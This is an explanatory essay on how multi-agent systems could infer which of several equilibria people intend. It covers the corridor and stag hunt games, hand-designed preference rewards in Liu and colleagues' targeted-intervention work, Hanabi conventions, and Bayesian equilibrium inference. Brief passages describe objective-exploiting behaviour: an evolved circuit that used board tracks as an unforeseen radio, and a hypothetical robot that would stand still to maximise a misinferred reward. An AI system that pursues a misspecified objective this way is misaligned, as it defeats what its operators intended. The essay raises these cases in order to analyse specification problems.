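# Inferring which equilibrium people want when they cannot state the goal

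## Why does a stated goal leave several equilibria to choose from?

Equilibrium selection is the question of which stable outcome a group of agents reaches, or should reach, when several are possible. It comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Engineers now face it too, because they build robots and software agents that have to act alongside people and each other. The task an engineer gives these agents often has many solutions that score equally well, but the people involved usually want a particular one. At present, designers mark that solution by hand with an extra reward. It is an open question whether a system could instead infer the solution from what people do, say, compare or answer, even when nobody can put the goal into words.

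### The corridor game

Two agents walk toward each other down a corridor. Each keeps to its own left or right without knowing which the other will choose. Each gets 1 if they choose the same side and pass, and 0 if they choose different sides and bump.

| | Other keeps Left | Other keeps Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A game, in the technical sense, is a list of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action, either always the same one (a pure strategy) or one drawn at random with fixed probabilities (a mixed strategy). A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others,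 so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

If the other agent plays Left, an agent gets 1 from playing Left and 0 from playing Right, so Left is the best response. Likewise, Right is the best response to Right. So (Left, Left) and (Right, Right) are both equilibria, and the two mismatched cells are not, since either agent could go from 0 to 1 by switching.

There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the other agent keeps Left with probability q, keeping Left has an expected payoff of q and keeping Right has an expected payoff of 1 − q. An agent has reason to randomise only when these are equal, at q = 1/2. If both agents toss a fair coin, each has an expected payoff of 1/2, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because Left and Right both give 1/2 against a coin toss. This equilibrium is bad because the agents match only half the time, and it is fragile because if either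 agent leans even slightly toward Left, the other's best response is to keep Left every time.

A person would state the goal as "do not collide". This rules out the mismatched cells and counts against the coin toss, but it does not distinguish (Left, Left) from (Right, Right), since both satisfy it perfectly. Swapping the words Left and Right throughout the table leaves it unchanged, so any method that uses only the payoffs has to treat the two equilibria alike, however intelligent it is.

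The philosopher David Lewis built his theory of convention on this table, as *Convention for One* (2026) recounts, with the choice of which side of the road to drive on as the illustration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses the same numbers for two friends who want to meet for dinner and have two restaurants to choose from. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) describes the engineering version, in which the agents can readily work out the optimal joint actions but have no way to decide which one to adopt.

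### What happens when agents learn

Engineers often let the agents find a strategy themselves. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, they train several agents in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) toward whatever earned more. In the corridor, the task reward is 1 for passing and 0 for bumping.

At the start of training, both agents choose more or less at random. Suppose one of them happens to go Left in 55 of the first 100 rounds. The other agent then tends to have earned slightly more reward from Left than from Right, so it starts to choose Left more often. This makes Left more rewarding for the first agent too, and the preference grows until both go Left every time. With different luck, the same program ends with both going Right. Training can stop at either equilibrium because neither agent can do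 better by changing only its own choice.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) examines a game with these payoffs in which agents in two separate training runs learn opposite conventions. Each run reaches a perfect score of 1, but when an agent from the first run is paired with one from the second, they score 0. The average over the two runs is also 1, so the failure doesn't show up in the training record.

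The same thing happens in more complex settings. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained ten agents to steer through a simulated road grid, each seeing only the squares near it. Across runs, two conventions emerged, one for each side of the road. Agents did well with the partners they had trained with and worse with agents from a run that had settled on the other side. Lerer and Peysakhovich call two equilibria incompatible when combining one player's policy from the first with everyone else's from the second does not produce an equilibrium. In the corridor, that combination causes a collision. They worry about a self-driving car that learns in simulation to avoid every crash while driving on the wrong side of the road.

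*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) tested five standard learning algorithms on team tasks. Overall, agents scored higher with teammates from their own training run than with agents from another run of the same algorithm with a different random seed. The experiment included only tasks where this effect was significant, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

One response is to design the algorithm so that every run reaches the same convention, which researchers call zero-shot coordination. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) accepts that such methods achieve this, but argues that agreement between runs does not imply agreement with humans. Its toy game shows how an algorithm can settle on a convention for reasons nobody chose. Random early play gets the score of one convention, S, a quarter of the time, and the score of the other, G, with probability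 2^(−2k) in a game of k steps, which is 1 in 64 for three steps. Standard algorithms typically end up at S because random play finds it much more often.

### The classical selection criteria

Game theorists debated how to choose between equilibria long before anyone trained agents this way. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined two criteria that use only the payoff table.

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets at least as much in it and at least one gets more. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer one when each player is unsure what the other will choose. In a two-by-two game with two pure equilibria, it is the one where the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger.

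The two criteria can select different equilibria. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. The numbers used here are Garrido-Merchán's.

| | Other hunts Stag | Other hunts Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt Stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Hunt Hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

(Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are both equilibria. (Stag, Stag) payoff-dominates because it gives each hunter 4 instead of 3. (Hare, Hare) risk-dominates because the product of the two hunters' losses from deviating alone is larger there. A hunter who alone abandons (Stag, Stag) drops from 4 to 3, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who alone abandons (Hare, Hare) drops from 3 to 1, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4.

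In a symmetric game like this one, multiplying losses amounts to asking which action does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Stag then yields an average of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and Hare yields 3. A hunter has to be more than two-thirds sure that the partner will choose Stag for Stag to have the higher expected payoff. This also matters in training, because a learning partner behaves almost at random early on. Garrido-Merchán reports that independent learners who explore do tend toward the risk-dominant equilibrium under a wide range of conditions. Harsanyi and Selten favoured giving priority to payoff dominance in 1988, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995.

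Neither criterion selects an equilibrium in the corridor game. Both equilibria give each agent a payoff of 1, and both have a product of 1 × 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, under Harsanyi and Selten's full theory, the players of such a game should randomise. Two agents that did this would bump into each other half the time.

Thomas Schelling argued that people can choose between equilibria by using information that is not in the payoffs. He asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York on a given day if they could not communicate beforehand, and most said noon at Grand Central Station. The payoffs don't favour Grand Central, but it stands out, and people expect others to notice that. Schelling called this kind of solution a focal point. A painted arrow on the corridor floor, or the side of the road on which the country drives, might work the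 same way. Some philosophers have questioned this explanation. Margaret Gilbert objected that an option's standing out gives nobody a reason to choose it unless others will choose it too, and Brian Skyrms asked how people come to know that others will.

For Lewis, much of the answer is precedent. People do what they did last time, and each repetition makes the next more likely. He defines a convention as a regularity that everyone in the group follows and expects the others to follow. They have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions, and they prefer general conformity so long as nearly everyone conforms. Some incompatible regularity would also have worked if people had followed it instead. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Critics have disputed nearly every clause, but the core idea matters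 most for equilibrium selection, namely that a convention is an equilibrium a group already follows although another would have been equally stable. *Convention for One* gives the example of walking on one side of the pavement, which is a rule in some societies. People could also walk anywhere and adjust as they meet, but the rule saves attention.

### Nobody has asked the person

Suppose a hospital runs two delivery robots along a corridor. Robots heading north carry the heavy loads, and all the patients' doors are on the east wall. If the robots keep Left, the loaded ones travel along the west wall, away from the doors. The ward manager would want Left if she thought about it.

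None of the four criteria identifies the equilibrium the manager wants, because none of them takes the manager's wish as an input. Payoff dominance and risk dominance use only the payoff table, and both result in a tie because the robots' payoffs don't depend on the doors. A focal point depends on what people would guess about one another, so it is probably Right if the country drives on the right. A convention is what a group already does, so it is certainly Right if the staff walk on the right.

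In theory, payoffs represent everything the players care about, so a game theorist might say that the table is wrong. Garrido-Merchán notes that a standard graduate textbook starts from the players' preferences and treats the payoffs as a way of writing them down. Raising the payoff for passing on the left from 1 to 1.1 would make (Left, Left) dominate on both criteria, with a product of 1.21 against 1. But a delivery robot's payoffs are a reward that somebody typed in, and the manager is not one of the players. Her preference enters the payoffs only if someone adds it, as a hand-written preference reward does, and to write that reward, the designer must already know which equilibrium the manager wants.

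### Behaviour, preference and intention

It is tempting to say that the system should find out "what people want" and leave it there. That phrase covers three different things.

In games with several equilibria, people's behaviour can easily differ from their preferences, meaning how they would rank the outcomes if the choice were theirs. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) recounts the economist Brian Arthur's account of lock-in, in which an inferior product, once most people have adopted it, becomes more useful to the next buyer than a superior rival. The same can happen in a corridor. A nurse might value passing on the left at 1.2 and passing on the right at 1, provided others do the same, but work in a building where everyone else keeps right. Keeping right is then worth 1 to her and keeping left is worth 0, so she keeps right every day. A colleague with the opposite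 preference does the same, which limits what anyone could infer about their preferences from behaviour alone.

A person's intention is what they want a system to bring about, which can differ from what they prefer for themselves. The ward manager may like walking on the right and still want the robots on the left. The intended equilibrium is the one wanted by the person responsible for the system or affected by it, whether or not they can describe it. These people may disagree. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), simulated groups with different tastes in berry colour each favoured a specific equilibrium, so the rules of a game alone do not determine which equilibrium its players would pick.

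Designers must also build a machine to pursue what its operators meant, because working out their intention does not by itself make the machine act on it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) illustrates this with evolution. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway.

### Why people cannot just say it

Asking the manager to write down which equilibrium she wants sometimes solves this problem. She could simply write "keep left", for example, but only if she realized there was a choice to make.

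People often leave a custom out of a stated goal because they don't notice that they follow it. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society with one language, whose members believe as a matter of religion that no other language is possible. He argued that their language is still a convention, even though none of them knows of an alternative. They would not understand being asked which language they would like to keep. In a milder case, hospital staff who have always kept right on the ward may never think of it as a choice, and so leave it out of any specification. Other customs are familiar but hard to put into numbers. Few people could say in centimetres how far apart they stand when they talk.

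The number of equilibria also grows with the number of situations the robots face. They will meet wheelchairs, trolleys, people on crutches, open doors and each other at corners. If there are ten kinds of encounter and each is a separate corridor game with two solutions, there are 2^10 = 1,024 collision-free ways to settle all ten, which is more than anyone will read through. The list would also be incomplete, because designers do not foresee every solution that a search can find. Soares cites an algorithm that was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit. It used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up the signal from nearby machines, which its designers had never considered possible.

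Finally, people can often recognise the right outcome without being able to define it. The manager sees a loaded robot brush past an opening door and knows at once that it is wrong, though none of her rules mentioned doors. Soares similarly observes that a formal test for a cat in a video is difficult if not impossible to write, yet engineers can train a program to recognise cats from examples. Training from examples might work for goals too, but Soares cautions that examples covering everything people thought of can still miss something that matters. If the two robots in every clip the manager approves pass on the left and also slow down, the clips fit "keep left" and "slow down" equally well.

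## How does a hand-designed preference reward select one equilibrium?

A designer who knows which equilibrium people want can add an extra reward that favours it. The designer must still work out how large the reward should be, which agents should get it, and whether the agents will settle on that equilibrium. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the designer guides only one agent. For example, nobody can instruct every car merging onto a highway at once, but if one car yields at the right moment, the others can coordinate around it.

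They score outcomes with a sum:

U_tot = U_task + U_sec

All the agents share a task reward, U_task, and only the targeted agent also receives a preference reward, U_sec. The targeted agent therefore tries to maximise U_tot = U_task + U_sec, while every other agent tries to maximise U_task alone. Several equilibria may achieve the highest possible U_task, and of these, Liu and colleagues call the one with the highest U_tot preferred.

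### A bonus in the corridor game

Let agent 1 be the targeted agent, and pay it a bonus e whenever it keeps Left, even if the agents bump.

| | Agent 2 keeps Left | Agent 2 keeps Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 keeps Left** | 1 + e, 1 | e, 0 |
| **Agent 1 keeps Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If we count the shared task reward once, U_tot is 1 + e at (Left, Left), 1 at (Right, Right), and e or 0 when the agents bump into each other. Any bonus e above 0 is enough to make the (Left, Left) equilibrium the best outcome.

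Reaching the preferred equilibrium is harder, because (Right, Right) remains an equilibrium as long as e is at most 1. If both agents keep Right, each gets 1. Agent 1 would get e by switching alone, and agent 2 would get 0. Liu and colleagues write that when each agent maximises its own utility, the agents arrive at the preferred equilibrium. The corridor game is a counterexample if "maximises" means that each agent responds as well as it can to the other, because both agents do that at (Right, Right).

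The bonus changes which equilibrium is safer. Agent 1 loses 1 + e by abandoning (Left, Left) alone and 1 − e by abandoning (Right, Right) alone. Agent 2 loses 1 in both cases. The product of the two agents' losses is 1 + e at (Left, Left) and 1 − e at (Right, Right), so (Left, Left) is risk-dominant for every e above 0.

When agents learn from each other's past choices, the bonus e lowers how often agent 2 must go Left before agent 1 prefers Left. If agent 2 goes Left with probability q, agent 1 expects q + e from Left and 1 − q from Right, so it prefers Left once q exceeds (1 − e)/2. With e = 0.1, that threshold is 45% instead of 50%. If agent 2 went Left in 47 of the first 100 rounds, Left is worth 0.57 to agent 1 and Right 0.53, so agent 1 leans Left, and agent 2 will follow once agent 1 goes Left more than half the time. If agent 2 went Left in only 40 rounds, Left is worth 0.50 and Right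 0.60, so agent 1 leans Right despite the bonus. If the agents settled on Right long ago, a bonus of 0.1 doesn't change what they do.

A designer could make (Left, Left) the only equilibrium by raising e above 1, because agent 1 then does better on the left whatever agent 2 does. But agent 1 now also prefers bumping on the left, for a reward of e, to passing on the right, for a reward of 1. This does no lasting harm if agent 2 is a robot that learns to move over, but if agent 2 is a nurse who has kept right for twenty years, agent 1 will keep driving at her.

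Liu and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming, in a footnote, that the additional outcome does not conflict with the task. In the corridor, the outcome "both keep Left" doesn't conflict with passing safely, but a large enough reward for it does, so the assumption has to cover the size and form of the reward as well as the outcome. The designer could instead give the bonus only when the agents pass each other on the left. Agent 1 then never receives it for a collision, but (Right, Right) remains an equilibrium however large the bonus is, because agent 1 gains nothing by switching alone.

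### Who depends on whom

Liu and colleagues use multi-agent influence diagrams to work out when guiding one agent is enough. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch published this way of drawing games in 2003. Squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for payoffs. An arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value at the arrow's source when it decides. An arrow into a diamond means that the payoff depends on that value. The corridor game has two squares and two diamonds, with arrows from both squares into both diamonds. No arrow joins the squares, because neither agent sees the other's choice before making its own.

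A companion drawing, the relevance graph, shows only the decisions. It has an arrow from decision A to decision B if finding the best rule for B requires knowing the rule at A. The formal test adds an imaginary dial to A that changes its rule. The graph has the arrow if knowing the dial's setting could help someone predict the payoff of the agent at B, even when they already know that agent's action there and everything the agent saw before taking it.

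In the corridor game, the arrows run both ways because each agent needs the other's rule to pick a side, so neither can go first. One standard remedy, centralised training with decentralised execution, is to train the agents together with shared information and then let them act separately. Liu and colleagues try to remove the cycle instead. In their diagrams, a guidance signal to every agent (global intervention) or to a single agent (targeted intervention) leaves a relevance graph without a cycle. The guided agent's rule comes first, and the others respond to it.

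The corridor game fits this picture if the signal determines agent 1's choice. A bonus alone does not determine it, because agent 1 still gets 1 for passing, and whether it passes depends on agent 2. By the definition above, both arrows therefore remain.

### The pre-policy and the effect it maximises

Liu and colleagues use a pre-policy to turn the preference reward into guidance. Their method, Pre-Strategy Intervention, builds on work by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, who asked what would happen in a game if some players committed to a policy before the others decided. The method adds a decision before the targeted agent's own. The pre-policy takes the agent's observations and a guidance signal that represents the wanted outcome, and produces a pre-strategy, which the agent uses as an additional input to its choice.

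In the software, the pre-policy is a small neural network. At each step it receives the agent's observation and the previous step's preference reward, and outputs a list of 16 to 256 numbers, depending on the experiment. The agent's main network uses this list, the guidance signal, when it evaluates the agent's options. Training adjusts all of these networks together to raise the sum of the task reward and the preference reward. The guidance signal therefore adds no information about what people want beyond the hand-written preference reward, which serves as both an input and a training score.

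The theory judges an intervention by its causal effect:

causal effect = P(U_tot = u\* with the intervention) − P(U_tot = u\* without it)

Here u\* is the value of U_tot at the wanted outcome, which is 1.1 in the corridor game with e = 0.1. Suppose unguided training ends at (Left, Left) in half of all runs, and training with some intervention ends there in nine runs out of ten. The intervention's causal effect is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The designer can't change the result of unguided training, so maximising the effect means maximising the probability of reaching u\* with the intervention. To calculate that probability, multiply the probability that the agents reach each equilibrium by the probability that it yields u\*, then sum over the equilibria. In the corridor game, (Left, Left) always yields u\* and (Right, Right) never does, so only the probability of reaching (Left, Left) matters. In actual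 training, Liu and colleagues maximise the total U_tot that the agents accumulate over an episode.

Their main theoretical result, Proposition 3.4, is weaker than a reader might hope. It states only that some intervention does not lower the probability of u\*, and that some intervention has the largest possible causal effect. The first claim holds because the designer can leave the agents alone. The second follows from the extreme value theorem, by which an upper semicontinuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its maximum. A function is upper semicontinuous if its value at each point is never lower than the values it approaches nearby.

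The proposition does not imply that the largest effect is greater than zero. For example, if two robots have already settled on Right and the intervention is a bonus that the designer can set anywhere from 0 to 0.5, the robots stay on Right whatever the designer chooses. The largest possible effect is then zero, and the proposition is still true. The proposition also does not imply that training will find the best intervention when a good one exists.

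The continuity assumption can also fail. Suppose the bonus e ranges from 0 to 2, and the robots keep right at e = 1 but move left at any higher value. The probability of (Left, Left) is 0 at e = 1 and 1 immediately above it, so this probability is not upper semicontinuous there. A best bonus still exists, but the proof no longer establishes it. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption with rock, paper, scissors, where the opponent's best response jumps when a player plays rock slightly too rarely. That is a good reason not to assume full continuity, but it doesn't show that upper semicontinuity holds.

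The worked example avoids the corridor's difficulty. Two companies share a warehouse, and each can set its robots to save space or to move goods quickly. They get 9 each if both save space and 5 each if both choose speed. If they differ, the company that saves space gets 3 and the other gets 6. Guiding company A toward saving space leads company B to do the same. But the classical criteria already favour this equilibrium, because it pays both companies more and the product of the losses from deviating is 3 × 3 = 9, against 2 × 2 = 4 when both choose speed. The intervention gets the companies out of a bad equilibrium, whereas the ward manager has to choose between two that are equally good by the robots' payoffs.

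### Three agents and three landmarks

The experiments begin in the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a simple two-dimensional simulator in which three agents have to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. There are six ways to assign the agents to the landmarks. Liu and colleagues picked one agent and one landmark by hand, and set the preference reward to the negative of the agent's distance from that landmark. Two assignments satisfy this preference, because the other two agents can divide the remaining landmarks in two ways. The reward therefore narrows the set of equilibria but doesn't select a single one, which the theory allows.

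They trained each method with five random seeds and plotted the mean scores with 95% confidence intervals. They did not tabulate the scores, so the plots show which methods scored higher but not exactly by how much.

Without the preference reward, the chosen agent did not particularly favor the chosen landmark. With the full method it did, and the team also performed better. Independent Q-learning, in which every agent learns alone, improved to about the level of value-decomposition networks, which train the agents jointly. The relevance graphs had predicted this kind of improvement. Liu and colleagues suggest that the guided agent's predictable movements make it easier for the others to divide up the rest.

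Another version rewarded the agent for approaching whichever landmark was farthest from its teammates. Even agents without this preference reward drifted toward the wanted behaviour, because it overlaps with doing the task well. The fixed landmark is therefore the better test of a preference that the task does not already encourage.

Which agent the designer guides also matters. In a team with one agent five times as fast as the other two, guiding a normal-speed agent gave somewhat better task scores than guiding the fast one. Liu and colleagues explain that the hard part was coordinating the two slower agents.

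### Hanabi and the 5 Save

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to play each colour in order from 1 to 5, and its score is the sum of the highest card it reaches in each colour, so the maximum is 25. On each turn, a player gives a teammate a hint about colour or number, discards a card, or plays one. A hint uses a token from a shared supply, and a discard recovers one. The team loses a life when someone plays a wrong card, and scores 0 if it loses all its lives.

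Because hints are scarce, experienced teams agree on what a hint means beyond its literal content. The H-Group, a mostly online group of players that started in 2016, maintains a long written list of such conventions. One is meant to prevent players from discarding 5s, since losing a 5 makes its colour impossible to complete and lowers the best possible score to 24. Players warn a teammate who is about to discard a 5, and under H-Group's *The 5 Save*, the warning must be a hint about the number 5.

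Liu and colleagues coded this convention by hand as a preference reward for one player in a two-player game. On each turn, their program checks whether that player's teammate holds a 5 that has received no hint. If so, the player gets −1 for any hint that indicates neither the number 5 nor the colour of such a 5. In all other cases, the player gets 0.

A player can avoid the penalty by never giving hints, even if the teammate throws away every 5. The task reward discourages withholding hints, since a team without hints plays badly, but a perfect preference score does not by itself mean that the team keeps its 5s.

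The reward also differs from the convention that the human players use. It accepts a colour hint, which an H-Group player would not read as a 5 Save. It also covers a 5 anywhere in the hand, while H-Group's *Save Clues* restricts these warnings to the card on the "chop", the one a player would discard next. In a further experiment on discarding from the chop, Liu and colleagues describe it as the newest card without a hint, while H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* defines it as the oldest. Their agents only had to understand each other, but with human partners such differences could ruin a game. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) reports that conventionally trained agents struggle to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

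The guided player learned to comply with the 5 Save reward, while players trained on the task reward alone mostly did not. The full method also achieved better task scores than LIIR and LAIES, two methods that give every agent an extra reward without targeting a convention. The comparison with LAIES is slightly uneven because Liu and colleagues left out one of its two components, which needs to see all the agents' actions during training. In a four-player version, the full method again scored higher than unguided training and a variant that guided every player.

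The most informative test of what selects the equilibrium is the one where Liu and colleagues removed the pre-policy and kept the preference reward. In both environments, the targeted agent still achieved the wanted outcome, but the task score was notably lower than with the full method. The hand-written reward was therefore enough to produce the wanted behaviour, and the pre-policy helped the agent pursue it without neglecting the task.

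Guiding both agents in the two-player game brought similar task scores to guiding one, but less compliance per player. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to give several agents goals that don't interfere with each other. That is plausible for Hanabi, where two players who follow the same hinting rule can duplicate each other's work, but it isn't true of every game. In the corridor game, giving both agents a bonus of 0.1 for Left, instead of just one, raises the product of losses at (Left, Left) from 1.1 to 1.21 and lowers the one at (Right, Right) from 0.9 to 0.81, so two bonuses favour Left more strongly than one.

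Compliance was also sensitive to noise that was absent from training. In the chop experiment, Liu and colleagues added noise to the players' estimates of which cards they held. The guided player kept to the convention when noise of size 0.2 was present in both training and testing. When noise of only 0.02 appeared in testing but not in training, the guided player complied no better than players who had never received the preference reward.

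The high compliance in Hanabi is some evidence that the agents converged to the preferred equilibrium, but not the strong evidence that Liu and colleagues take it to be. The reward depends on only one habit of one player, and many complete strategies for Hanabi include that habit. Showing that a pair had reached an equilibrium would require searching for a better strategy for each player against the other's fixed one and finding none. The 5 Save also isn't a neutral choice like Left or Right, because Liu and colleagues selected it as a convention that helps teams score well. The fixed landmark is closer to the ward manager's problem.

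### What a substitute would have to supply

These experiments depended on human judgement at several points. Liu and colleagues chose which agent to guide and what outcome to aim for, and wrote the formula that measures progress toward it. They set the weight of this preference reward against the task reward, from 0.02 in some Hanabi runs to 0.6 in some landmark runs. The method also relies on someone drawing the influence diagram correctly, which they acknowledge is hard in realistic settings. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, note that every kind of game they review requires someone to elicit the players' utilities or preferences, which they call a demanding task.

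Liu and colleagues mention that human feedback could provide the desired outcome, but they do not test this. Their plans for future work include learning the diagram from data, guiding several agents, choosing which agents to guide, and adding language models to help the guided agent adapt to unfamiliar teammates, but they do not include inferring the desired outcome.

A system that inferred the preference would first have to get the direction right. In the corridor game, the designer knows only one fact that the task reward lacks, which is whether the agents should keep Left or Right. If the system guesses wrong and gives agent 1 a bonus of 0.1 for keeping Right, (Right, Right) becomes risk-dominant by the same margin, 1.1 to 0.9. The agents learn just as smoothly and still score a perfect 1 on the task. Because the mistake would not show up in any training curve, the evidence for the direction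 has to come from the people concerned.

The system would also have to produce a reward that the training program can compute at every step. When a manager watches a robot brush past a door and says "That was wrong", the comment refers to the whole episode and doesn't identify the moment or the feature that made it wrong. The Hanabi reward, by contrast, penalizes a particular hint on a particular turn.

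The preference bonus also needs a size. A person who says she prefers Left to Right hasn't said how strongly, yet a bonus of 0.1 and a bonus of 1.5 lead to robots that behave quite differently. Further information, or a rule set by the designer, has to determine how much task performance to give up for the preference.

Finally, the assumption that the preference does not conflict with the task becomes harder to justify when a system infers the preference formula from examples. Liu and colleagues could inspect their formulas before using them, but an inferred formula may reward behavior nobody intended. If the system concludes from the manager's approved clips that she values slowness rather than keeping left, a robot earns the highest preference reward by standing still in the corridor and delivering nothing.

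## Can a system infer the intended equilibrium while people are acting?

A robot can watch which way an approaching person moves and adapt, without waiting for anyone to state a preference. In the corridor game, direction is the only fact that a hand-written preference reward adds, and the robot gets evidence about it within seconds. But this is evidence about the equilibrium people are playing, which may not be the one they want.

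### Two drifts to the left

Suppose a delivery robot meets a nurse and assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses, that she is playing Left and that she is playing Right. She then drifts to her left. Say that people who mean to keep left do this with probability 0.8, and people who mean to keep right do it with probability 0.3, because they also dodge wet patches and look at their phones. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

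belief in Left = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73

If she drifts left again, 0.73 becomes the new starting probability and the belief in Left rises to 0.88. Each left drift multiplies the odds of Left by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7.

The answer depends heavily on the starting probability. If nine out of ten people in the building keep right, the robot should start at 0.1 for Left, and the same two drifts raise it only to 0.44. Recorded encounters could supply the starting probability.

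The calculation also assumes that the second drift is independent of the first, given the side she means to keep to. If the robot's software counts one long sidestep as ten separate drifts, the robot's belief in Left exceeds 0.9999, although the sidestep is one piece of evidence and justifies only 0.73.

### From two sides to curved paths

In real encounters, people choose their speed and direction continuously rather than picking one of two labelled options, and several people may be crossing at once. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) extended the calculation to this setting in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*.

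In a differential game, the players' positions change continuously and each player tries to minimise a cost. In a general-sum game, one player's gain need not be another's loss. In the main example, a robot and two humans cross an open space. Each wants to reach a goal within ten seconds, with little effort, at low speed and without a collision. The robot knows everyone's goals and costs, but not who will pass whom on which side.

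The method first samples starting strategies at random, in this case S-shaped paths with various turn rates and accelerations. For each one, a solver simulates the resulting paths. Near those paths, it replaces the game with a simpler one that has linear motion and quadratic costs, and solves that game exactly. It then repeats the process with the new strategies until they stop changing.

The result is an approximate local Nash equilibrium, "local" meaning that no player gains by slightly changing its own strategy. No theorem guarantees that such equilibria exist in every game, but the solver found them in all of these experiments. The solver is deterministic, so the same starting point always leads to the same equilibrium and can serve as its label.

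The robot treats the humans' equilibrium, k, as a hidden state and updates its belief b whenever it observes everyone's positions and movement, x. With primes marking the next time step, the exact update is

b′(k′) ∝ ∫∫ p(x′ | x̂) · p(k′, x̂ | u′, k, x) · b(k) dx̂ dk

Here x̂ is the state the game predicts for the next step, and u′ is the robot's own action. The first factor measures how well the prediction matches what happened. The second accounts for the possibility that people change equilibrium in response to the robot. The integral is over every equilibrium and every prediction, and it is generally intractable because nobody can list all the equilibria.

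Peters and colleagues therefore approximate it with a technique similar to a particle filter, which represents a belief as a finite set of weighted guesses. Each sampled equilibrium is a particle that starts with weight 1. At every step, the robot re-solves the game for each particle, predicts the next state, and multiplies the particle's weight by p(x′ | x̂). It merges particles whose paths nearly coincide and divides each weight by the total to get the belief.

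For p(x′ | x̂), Peters and colleagues use a normal distribution around the prediction, with a variance of 0.1. Suppose Left and Right predict headings for the nurse that differ by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) at each step of a tenth of a second, and she does exactly what Left predicts. Judging by heading alone, each step multiplies the odds of Left by e^(0.1²/0.2), which is only 1.05. After two seconds, or 20 steps, the belief in Left is 0.73. With half the variance, it would be 0.88. How quickly the robot becomes confident thus depends on a variance chosen by hand, and they call their choice of distribution "somewhat arbitrary".

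Finally, the robot carries out its part of the most likely equilibrium. Averaging the equilibria would be worse, because a robot that took the midpoint between passing on the left and passing on the right would collide head-on with the other person.

### What the simulations found

With two players, the solver found two kinds of equilibrium, which differ in who goes first. The first player does slightly better, so neither equilibrium is better for both. With three players, it found eight kinds. In two of them, everyone circles the middle, either clockwise or counterclockwise, and all three players do best in these. In the other six, the players cross one after another, with one equilibrium for each possible order.

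In the prediction test, the robot only watched. Over 100 simulations with three players, Peters and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that predicted from a randomly chosen equilibrium and also re-solved it after each observation. Both had low squared errors at the start and end of the ten-second forecast because both were given the players' current positions and goals. In between, when the players resolve their conflicts, inferring the equilibrium made the error significantly smaller. Peters and colleagues plot these errors but do not report numerical averages.

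In the next 100 simulations, the robot also took part. It and the two simulated humans all had lower costs than when the robot stuck to one random equilibrium. With five players, the robot's own advantage was larger, because a random choice is less likely to fit when there are more equilibria.

With three players, updating one equilibrium took just under 2 milliseconds, so updating 50 particles takes about a tenth of a second, or one time step. With five players and 150 particles, a full update took 19.7 seconds on a single processor thread. The average update took only 3.2 seconds, still 32 time steps, because many particles merged or dropped out.

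All the humans were simulated, and they followed equilibria of the same game that the robot was solving. The robot's cost functions were therefore correct, and the simulated humans always agreed with each other. These results show that the inference works when its assumptions hold. Peters and colleagues left a study with real people to future work.

### Finding all the candidates

Random starting points are wasteful because many of them lead to the same equilibrium. *MultiNash-PF* (Bhatt, Askari and colleagues, 2024) searches more systematically and adds hard constraints, such as a minimum distance of 3 metres between agents. In its games, each agent's cost depends only on its own path, and the agents affect each other only through the shared constraints. Every local minimum of the summed costs is therefore a local equilibrium of the game, so the method can find equilibria by minimising that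 sum.

To find several minima, a particle filter generates complete paths for all agents, concentrating on those that stay near each agent's direct route and respect the constraints. The method then groups similar paths, and a standard solver refines each group's average into an equilibrium.

In the hardest test, two agents swapped places around an obstacle with a radius of 4 metres. They could pass it on opposite sides in two ways, or on the same side with one yielding in four ways. MultiNash-PF found all six equilibria in each of 100 runs, using six solver calls and an average of 3.36 seconds. Random starts needed an average of 18.64 calls and 6.71 seconds. That number of calls is roughly what chance predicts, since collecting all of six equally likely items takes 14.7 random draws on average. Bhatt and colleagues could stop the random search at six equilibria only because they already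 knew how many there were, which nobody would know in an unfamiliar ward.

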